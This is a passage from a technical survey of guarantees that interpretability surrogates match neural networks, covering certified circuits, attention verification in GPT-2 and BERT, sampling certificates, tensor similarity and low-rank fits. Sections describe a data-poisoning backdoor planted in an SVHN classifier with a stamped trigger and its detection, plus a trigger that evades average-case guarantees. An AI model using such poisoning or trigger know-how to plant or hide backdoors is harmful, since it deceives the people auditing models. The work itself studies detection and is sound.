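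Patching robustness is easy to achieve on a small region. As the region shrinks towards the image, the value that replaces each removed unit approaches the unit's original value, and even a circuit with no units reproduces the output. On MNIST at a radius of 0.005, the certified circuits had 11.3 units, compared with 19 to 20 for the searches that replaced removed units with zero or average values. In one run that required both guarantees, the search removed every unit. The size of a small certified circuit may therefore be due more to the small region than to a simple mechanism.

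### When adding units breaks a circuit

Adding units to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. In one of the paper's examples, the input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and three hidden units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $x$. The output is the first minus the second plus the third, which equals $x$. A circuit with only the third unit is exact if the others are set to zero, but adding the first changes the output to $2x$.

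This can also stop the search too early. Removing any single hidden unit from the full network changes the output to 0 or $2x$, so the search returns the full network even though one hidden unit is enough.

Hadad and colleagues prove that adding units to a circuit preserves its guarantees under two conditions. First, the circuit must meet both guarantees at once, for every input in $\mathcal{Z}$ combined with every set of replacement values from a region $\mathcal{Z}'$ that contains $\mathcal{Z}$. Second, whenever some units' values come from one input in $\mathcal{Z}'$ and other units' values come from another, a single input in $\mathcal{Z}'$ must produce the same combination. A unit that joins the circuit takes a value that the guarantee already allowed as a replacement, so the larger circuit introduces no new cases. Under these conditions, the search returns a circuit from which no unit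 or group of units can be removed without breaking the guarantees.

The second condition is too strong for ordinary deep networks. The first layer's values determine the second layer's, so values from two different inputs can be combined only if the second layer is constant over the region. One remedy would be to let each removed unit take any value in an interval computed layer by layer. This would make adding units safe again, but the circuit would have to stay faithful under more replacement values and would probably be larger. The two conditions affect only the claims about minimal size, not the certificates of faithfulness.

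The same conditions give a lower bound on circuit size. If removing a group of units from the full network breaks faithfulness, every faithful circuit must contain at least one unit from that group. The smallest set that includes a unit from every such group is therefore no larger than the smallest faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues computed this bound on MNIST using groups of up to three units, which took thousands of checks per image. Some circuits from the simple search matched the bound.

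### Certified statements about attention

Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Zhang and colleagues handle these products with polynomial zonotopes. Like the zonotopes in VeryDiff, these build a set from variables between −1 and 1, but they also allow products of those variables. Zhang and colleagues found that two attention heads in GPT-2 small that appear to do the same job differ sharply in stability.

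Suppose a query is $1+0.1a$ and a key is $1-0.1a$, with $a$ between −1 and 1. Their product is exactly $1-0.01a^2$, which lies between 0.99 and 1. Treating query and key as separate intervals from 0.9 to 1.1 gives a range from 0.81 to 1.21.

The method answers three questions about a head when every coordinate of the token embeddings can change by up to a given radius:

- Does the same token, or the same group of top tokens, always receive the most attention?
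- Do certain chosen tokens always receive at least a given share of the attention?
- How much can the entropy of the attention weights vary? Entropy is low when attention is concentrated on a few tokens.

For the top token, the method can ignore softmax, because softmax never changes the order of the scores. It writes another token's score minus the top token's score as a quadratic polynomial and adds up the largest value each term can take. For example, $-1 + 0.3a - 0.2b + 0.1ab - 0.2a^2$ is at most $-1+0.3+0.2+0.1+0 = -0.4$, so the other token always scores lower than the top token.

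Answering the other two questions uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the first token's weight is between 0.45 and 0.7, the second's between 0.2 and 0.5, and the third's between 0.2 and 0.3. The first two ranges overlap, but the second token's weight can't exceed the first's, because the first and third weights add up to at least 0.65, which leaves at most 0.35 for the second.

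Passing these sets through one layer after another makes them far too large. In a four-layer toy transformer at a radius of 0.005, this approach certified the top token in 12.5% of cases in the third layer and none in the fourth. Zhang and colleagues instead replace all the earlier layers with one linear approximation at the original input, plus a remainder for its error. This raised the rates to 95% in the third layer and 85% in the fourth.

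The table gives results for pretrained models. The last column is the share of cases in which neither random sampling nor a gradient-based attack found a counterexample.

| Model | Property | Radius | Certified | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, 4.4 million parameters | Top token, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| BERT-tiny | Predicted sentiment | 0.002 | 95% | 98% |
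| GPT-2 small, 124 million | Top token, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small | Top token, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 small | Top token, third layer | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 small | Predicted next token | 0.002 | 40% | 90% |
| GPT-2 medium, 355 million | Top token, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |

Beyond the first layer, these certificates are not full proofs. A proof needs an upper bound on the remainder over the whole region, but Zhang and colleagues estimate it from 30 sampled points and multiply the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, attacks showed that two GPT-2 certificates were false, so they raised the factor to 2 for that model's predictions. In the toy transformer, a proved bound on the remainder was at least 75 times larger than the estimate.

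Some first-layer results are also hard to reconcile. For GPT-2 small at a radius of 0.001, the paper certifies the share of attention on the chosen tokens in 95.4% of cases, but only 89.0% survived attack. A valid certificate rules out every successful attack, so either at least one figure is wrong or the two measure different things.

A certified statement about attention can help bound a surrogate's error, but is not enough by itself. Suppose one token always gets at least a share $\tau$ of a head's attention, and every value vector has length at most $R$. Replacing the head's weighted average with that token's value vector then causes an error of at most $2(1-\tau)R$. With $\tau = 0.95$ the bound is $0.1R$. The experiments on pretrained models used $\tau = 0.2$, which gives $1.6R$, little better than the $2R$ that holds for any two vectors of length at most $R$.

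Stable attention also doesn't mean a head is important. In a toy model with two heads, the head with more stable attention was the better one to remove. Over 20 training runs, accuracy under attack averaged 84.5% when the certificates were used to choose which head to remove, compared with 78.5% when gradient size was used.

### Certificates from sampling

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses "certified" in a statistical sense. The evaluator specifies a score between 0 and 1, a distribution of inputs, and a distribution of interventions on the network's internal activations. The certificate is a confidence bound on the average score over both distributions.

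For a fixed number of independent runs $n$, Hoeffding's inequality puts the sample average within $\varepsilon$ of the true average with probability at least $1-p$ if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/p)}{2\varepsilon^2} .$$

Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 runs, whatever the size of the model. This guarantee fails if the evaluator keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which stay valid however often the evaluator checks.

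The more efficient version works like a series of bets against each possible value of the average. If a value is correct, the bets against it have at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20, so the method can reject any value once the bets against it reach that level. It needs fewer runs when the scores vary little.

Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Each test runs the model on a corrupted prompt but restores the circuit's activations from the original prompt. The score is the share of the model's original preference for the right name that this restores. For the 13-head circuit, 102 samples were enough to certify an average score above 0.90, and 357 were enough for 0.95. The three-head circuit needed 110 and 840 samples for the same two thresholds.

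These numbers make sampling far more practical than verification for a model of this size, and the result applies to a whole distribution of prompts. But the average score can be 0.95 even if the score is zero on 5% of prompts, and there is no way to tell from the certificate which prompts those are. By contrast, a guarantee over a region covers every point in the region but nothing outside it.

The choice of distribution can also change the result substantially. In one test, Asiaee replaced some activations in an MNIST network with those from a second image, made the same swap in a pruned version, and checked whether the two networks still predicted the same class. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but the same two networks agreed only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

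### From small regions to the whole input domain

Hadad and colleagues find a different circuit for each group of three images, which is one obstacle to a global description. The 100 certified circuits do not provide a single circuit that works near all 300 images, let alone on every possible image.

Covering the domain with small boxes is as infeasible as testing it densely, since 784-pixel images would take about $10^{1332}$ boxes of radius 0.01. Even realistic images are far apart compared with the size of these boxes, since two handwritten digits usually differ by close to 1 in some pixel, about 100 times the radius.

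Certified circuits are larger when the input region is larger. On MNIST, increasing the radius from 0.005 to 0.05 raised the average size from 14.5 to 28.8 units. On TaxiNet at a radius of 0.01, the circuits kept 7.9 of the 8 filters.

Some of this growth comes from the verifier. Nine of the MNIST network's ten output units have no effect on the correct class's logit, so the other 25 units always reproduce it exactly. The search kept 28.8 units on average, so it kept some that it could have removed without any error. It also took about 50 seconds per unit at this radius, which suggests many checks reached the 45-second limit. Tools that track the difference between two networks directly might certify smaller circuits here.

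A guarantee on a small region can also hold just because the network's output changes little there. If the network's logit changes by less than 2 within a box, a surrogate that always returns the logit from the centre of the box passes with a tolerance of 2. This surrogate does not show how the network uses its input, and it may fail on another image. A circuit that passes in boxes around many different images is better evidence of a real mechanism, because no single constant could match the network on all of them.

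Zhang and colleagues also built sets that contain five paraphrases of a sentence and everything between them. These sets are up to 3,500 times as wide as their usual boxes. In BERT-tiny's first layer, they certified the top token for one attention head in 43% to 57% of cases and for the other in 0% to 57%, depending on the set. The usual boxes had shown no difference between the two heads.

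## Guarantees that average over inputs or use observed activations

Circuit certificates cover every input in a few tiny boxes. Other guarantees apply to larger models and far larger sets of inputs, but they bound only the average error or the error in the directions that a network's activations usually take.

Some of these guarantees are averages that need no data, which can make them look like worst-case bounds. For example, the mean of $x^2$ over a standard normal distribution is exactly 1, which can be calculated from a formula without samples. Similarly, a formula can give the average agreement between two networks over all inputs, using only their weights.

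### Tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues do this for networks whose outputs are polynomials, built from bilinear layers and a polynomial version of attention. Their measure, tensor similarity, is the cosine between two networks $f$ and $g$ when the input coordinates are independent standard normal variables:

$$\mathrm{sim}(f,g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x)\cdot g(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x)\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert g(x)\rVert^2}} .$$

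The method weights each input by its probability density. It therefore measures similarity "across ALL inputs", as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say in an online post about it, but doesn't count them all equally.

For one output of a bilinear layer, $f(x) = x^\top Q x$ and $g(x) = x^\top R x$ with symmetric $Q$ and $R$. The expected product is a sum of terms $Q_{ij}R_{kl}\,\mathbb{E}[x_i x_j x_k x_l]$, and the expectation is zero unless the four indices match in pairs. Pairing $i$ with $j$ and $k$ with $l$ gives the product of the traces (the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries). The other two pairings each give $\mathrm{tr}(QR)$. Hence

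$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,g(x)] = \mathrm{tr}\,Q\;\mathrm{tr}\,R + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(QR).$$

If the score is exactly 1, the two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor. The cosine reaches 1 only if $f - \lambda g$ has a mean square of zero for some $\lambda > 0$, and a polynomial with a mean square of zero under this distribution is zero everywhere. After rescaling, the worst-case error is therefore zero on any domain.

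Deeper networks need a more efficient algorithm, which works through the layers one at a time. With this algorithm, a score of 1 still proves that two networks are equal up to a factor, but a low score does not prove that they differ. For example, one network might compute $x_1x_2$ and then square it, while another computes $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ and then multiplies them. Both output $x_1^2x_2^2$, but the algorithm in the paper's appendix gives them a score of 0.

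The experiments mostly compare checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training. In one, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues inserted a backdoor into a one-layer classifier for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelled those images as 9. The classifier then classified 96% of stamped images as 9, while its test accuracy on clean images stayed at 81%. The table shows how far each measure separates the checkpoints before and after the attack, measured as the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity between the groups.

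| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all digits | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Stamped images reveal the change most clearly, but using them requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity requires a checkpoint from before the attack, and it shows which class changed but not that the change is a backdoor.

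In another experiment, the same kind of classifier learned the digits in stages, then trained without the 9s, then with them again. The digit-9 score grouped the checkpoints by whether 9s were in the current training data, with almost no similarity between the two groups. For a network learning addition modulo 113, tensor similarity showed that the function kept changing after validation accuracy reached 100%. It also showed sharp transitions during the training of a two-layer language model, where other measures distinguished only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. No one yet knows what changed at those transitions.

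In a toy task, the Gaussian assumption mattered little for most input distributions. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained small networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine different input distributions. For eight of them, tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with the cosine between outputs on the actual inputs. For the ninth, in which the last number was always −10, the correlation was 0.61. For those inputs, many of the weights had no effect on the answer but still affected the similarity score.

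### A score of 0.999999 with a 100% error

Take a network that outputs the squared length of a 1,000-dimensional input, and a surrogate that leaves out the first coordinate. $Q$ is then the identity matrix, and $R$ is the identity with its first diagonal entry set to zero. Their traces are 1,000 and 999, and $\mathrm{tr}(QR)$ is 999. The formula gives

$$\frac{1000\cdot 999 + 2\cdot 999}{\sqrt{(1000^2+2\cdot 1000)(999^2+2\cdot 999)}} = \sqrt{\frac{999\cdot 1002}{1000\cdot 1001}} \approx 0.999999 .$$

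Yet on the input $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, the network outputs 1 and the surrogate outputs 0. By the spectral-tail bound, the worst-case error on a ball of radius $r$ is $r^2$. This is also the network's largest output on the ball, so a surrogate that always returns zero has the same worst-case error.

The score is so high because a typical Gaussian input has a squared length of about 1,000, to which the missing coordinate contributes about 1. The chance that this coordinate supplies even a tenth of the output is less than one in $10^{23}$. (The appendix's algorithm leaves out the product of the traces and gives 0.9995, which is still close to 1.)

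A backdoor that added another $x_1^2$ to the network's output would also give a score of 0.999999. The SVHN backdoor was far more visible because learning it substantially changed the classifier's outputs on random noise, but learning a different backdoor is not guaranteed to do this.

The score gives a worst-case bound, but a weak one. If $E$ is the difference between the two matrices, the mean squared error is $(\mathrm{tr}\,E)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(E^2)$, which is at least twice the squared operator norm of $E$. The error on a ball of radius $r$ is therefore at most $r^2/\sqrt2$ times the root-mean-square error. In the example, guaranteeing that the error never exceeds 1% of the largest output would require a score within about $10^{-10}$ of 1. The largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1 is $6\times10^{-8}$ away, so 32-bit arithmetic would round such a score to exactly 1.

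For inputs with the norm of a typical 1,000-dimensional Gaussian vector, this argument bounds the worst-case error by 707 times the root-mean-square error. For three bilinear layers without biases, the output has degree 8 and the factor is about 5 billion.

### Least-squares polynomials for ReLU networks

An ordinary MLP is not a polynomial, but one can calculate which polynomial is closest to it on average. Nora Belrose and Alice Rigg, in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, choose the polynomial $g$ of a given degree that minimizes

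$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - g(x)\rVert^2$$

when the inputs are Gaussian or come from a mixture of Gaussians. They prefer the Gaussian because, among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, it assumes the least about the data.

For a linear $g$, this is ordinary regression. The slopes are the inverse covariance matrix of the inputs times the covariance between inputs and outputs. The second covariance normally has to come from samples, but for Gaussian inputs a result called Stein's lemma gives it exactly. If a hidden unit has pre-activation $y$ and activation function $\phi$, then

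$$\mathrm{Cov}(\phi(y), x_j) = \mathrm{Cov}(y, x_j)\;\mathbb{E}[\phi'(y)].$$

ReLU's slope is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise, so the last factor is the probability that the unit is active. The best linear surrogate therefore replaces each ReLU with a straight line whose slope is that probability. Belrose and Rigg derive similar formulas for quadratics and for gated units.

For example, the best linear fit to a single ReLU with a standard normal pre-activation $y$ is $0.40 + 0.5y$, which explains 73% of the variance. The best quadratic, $0.20 + 0.5y + 0.20y^2$, explains 97%, and its root-mean-square error is only 0.11. But at $y = 10$ it returns 25.1 instead of 10, and at $y = -10$ it returns 15.1 instead of 0.

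As with GELU, the minimax quadratic on [−10, 10] has a worst-case error of 0.625. Its root-mean-square error under the same normal distribution is 0.36, more than three times that of the least-squares fit, so a low average error and a low worst-case error require different polynomials.

For an MNIST classifier with one hidden ReLU layer, quadratic fits explained over 95% of the output variance, even at the end of training. The inputs came from a mixture of Gaussians with the same means and covariances as the ten digit classes. Linear fits became much worse between roughly 500 and 4,000 training steps, while quadratic fits hardly changed. Belrose and Rigg interpret this as a phase in which the network learns quadratic features.

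The closed-form solution for the quadratics uses the covariance matrix of the pairwise products of pixels. A 784-pixel image has 307,720 of these products, so the matrix has about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg therefore started from the solution for standard normal inputs, where the matrix is diagonal, and adjusted it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture.

They also tested whether the surrogates describe the network on unusual images. They used the linear surrogate's coefficients to find the ten pixel patterns that affect its outputs, then removed these patterns from the test images one by one. The ReLU network's accuracy fell along with the surrogates' accuracy. It was below 50% after four removals and close to chance after ten, although people could still read the digits.

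This is good evidence that the surrogate captures directions the network relies on, including on images unlike the training data. But the attack searches for inputs on which both the surrogate and the network fail. Estimating the worst-case error would require searching for inputs on which their outputs differ most.

### Low-rank surrogates fitted to observed activations

Compression methods often replace the Gaussian assumption with activations recorded on real data. Plain truncation gives the low-rank matrix closest to the original weights, while a data-driven method gives the one whose outputs on the recorded activations are closest to those of the original weights.

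Plain truncation and a data-driven method can keep different directions, as the first section's two-by-two matrix shows. The matrix stretches inputs by 9 along $(1,1)$ and by 1 along $(1,-1)$. Suppose the recorded inputs have a root-mean-square size of 1 along the first direction and 20 along the second. Plain truncation keeps the first direction and has a root-mean-square error of 20. A data-driven method keeps the second, which lowers that error to 9 but raises the worst-case error on a ball of radius $r$ from $r$ to $9r$.

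Zhang and Saab prove three theorems that help explain why data-driven methods work well. They assume that a hidden low-rank network exists and that the trained network's pre-activations equal the hidden network's plus random noise. In the first theorem, the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the layer has $d$ inputs and $m$ outputs, and the hidden matrix has rank $r$. With $n$ recorded activations, the data-driven method recovers the hidden layer's outputs with a mean squared error of at most a constant times

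$$\frac{r(d+m)}{nm}\,\sigma^2 + \epsilon ,$$

with high probability, where $\epsilon$ allows for a further mismatch. With 768 inputs and outputs, rank 64 and 100,000 recorded activations, the first term is about 0.13% of the noise variance, before the unspecified constant.

The bound applies to the distance between the surrogate and the hidden network. The trained network differs from the hidden one by the noise, so a surrogate that closely matches the hidden network can still differ from the trained one by about $\sigma$ on average. The guarantee also covers only the recorded activations. In a real network, the part that the low-rank matrix misses is a fixed function of the input, so an unusual input can make that part large.

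The second theorem requires only approximately low-rank outputs, but its error shrinks much more slowly as the amount of data grows. The third adds ReLU. In practice, methods that account for ReLU lose less accuracy, but Zhang and Saab acknowledge that their bound doesn't reflect this.

Other work fits surrogates to recorded activations without such theorems. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) replaces transformer MLPs with linear functions and measures perplexity on held-out text. It reports condition numbers of $10^7$ to $10^8$ for the activations, so they vary at least ten million times as much in some directions as in others. The regression therefore has almost no information about how the MLP responds in the directions where the activations vary least.

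*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) fits polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the part of GPT-2 small's MLPs that a linear fit misses. For this step it reduces the inputs to the 50 directions with the most variance, which hold over 95% of the total. The polynomials therefore ignore the other 718 directions, and a test on more text of the same kind would rarely reveal errors caused by ignoring them.

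### Balanced truncation through the layers

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, treat a transformer's layers as steps in time and fit a separate linear model at each layer they analyse. At layer $\ell$, they describe the residual stream by a list of features $z_\ell$, some of which are nonlinear functions of it. They then fit matrices $A$ and $B$ so that

$$z_{\ell+1} \approx A z_\ell + B u_\ell ,$$

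where $u_\ell$ is the output of the attention sublayer. A third matrix reads off the quantity of interest, such as a logit.

Balanced truncation, a method from control engineering, shrinks a linear model that uses the same $A$ and $B$ at every step. It combines the features into modes and gives each mode a Hankel singular value $\sigma_i$. This value is large if the inputs drive the mode strongly and the mode strongly affects the output. The method keeps the $r$ modes with the largest values. The classical bound limits the output error to

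$$2\sum_{i>r}\sigma_i$$

times the size of the input sequence, where the size of a sequence is the square root of its summed squares over all steps.

For example, suppose the only dropped mode halves at each step, adds the input, and outputs its value. Its Hankel singular value is $1/(1-0.5^2) = 1.33$, so the bound is twice that, or 2.67. With a constant input of 1, the mode settles at 2, which is the true worst case.

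The classical bound treats all input directions alike, but attention outputs vary much more along a few of them. Dhor and Chen calculate an effective rank by dividing the total variance by the variance in the widest direction. For Qwen3-8B-Base, it was 10.8 out of a possible 4,096. They therefore weight the inputs by their observed covariance before calculating the singular values. If the variances fall off as a power law, this should multiply the bound by about $\sqrt{10.8/4096}$, making it roughly 20 times smaller.

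The tighter bound also covers every input sequence, but it measures an input's size relative to the usual variation in its direction. If attention outputs typically vary by 10 along one direction and by 0.01 along another, a step of 1 has size 0.1 along the first and 100 along the second. An adversary can therefore cause a large error with a small step in a direction where outputs usually vary little. Dhor and Chen state that their bound describes typical inputs, not a worst-case adversarial signal.

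Both bounds compare the fitted linear model with a smaller one. They would apply to the transformer only if the fitted model matched it exactly. The table compares the conditions with the paper's measurements on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Condition | Measurement |
|---|---|
| The features evolve exactly linearly | Relative error of 0.15 to 0.30 per layer with the main set of features |
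| The same matrices apply at every layer | Fitting one model to all layers, instead of one per layer, raised the error on held-out data from 0.26 to 0.43 in GPT-2 small |
| Every mode fades with depth | One mode grew by 11% to 29% per layer when the features included the logarithm of the vector's length |
| Attention outputs do not depend on the features | Correlation of 0.82 to 0.96 in the most dependent direction |

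The last condition is particularly important for a surrogate because an error at one layer of a transformer changes what later attention layers output, which can cause further errors. The linear model takes the attention outputs as given, so its bound doesn't account for these changes or the errors they cause.

A bound on the transformer would also need the largest fitting error over all inputs, but the measured errors are averages over recorded text. Dhor and Chen did not calculate the truncation bound for any of the three models.

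Even an accurate linear model might not be easy to interpret. In GPT-2 small, deleting the eight modes most relevant to a name-completion task removed 25% of the model's preference for the right name, whereas deleting the eight directions of greatest variance removed 60%.

### When an average is enough

Average guarantees are useful partly because worst-case bounds for deep networks are loose. If the distribution resembles real inputs, an average also gives little weight to vectors that no text or image produces. It also limits how common large errors can be. For example, if a logit's root-mean-square error is 0.1, at most 1% of inputs can have an error above 1. That may be enough to decide whether a compressed model is suitable for ordinary use. Unlike estimates from heuristic arguments, this limit is a theorem, provided that the average is exact and the inputs come from the stated distribution.

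The objection to averaging over inputs is that people often want a guarantee because they worry about rare inputs. Suppose one input in 10,000 contains a trigger that raises a logit by 5, and a surrogate matches the network perfectly except that it ignores the trigger. The root-mean-square error is 0.05, but an attacker can include the trigger in every input and make the error 5 each time. For backdoors and adversarial inputs, this objection seems decisive unless the auditor can identify the rare inputs and average over those instead.

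The choice of distribution also determines which errors go undetected. A Gaussian with equal variance in every direction gives some weight to directions absent from the data, which is how tensor similarity could detect a backdoor without the trigger. But in high dimensions, each direction gets very little weight. A fit to recorded activations is more accurate in common directions but may be arbitrarily wrong in rare ones.

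The eigenvalues of $Q-R$ give both the average and the worst-case error for one output of a bilinear layer. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the root-mean-square error under Gaussian inputs is 0.17% of the network's root-mean-square output, while the worst-case error is 100% of the network's largest output.
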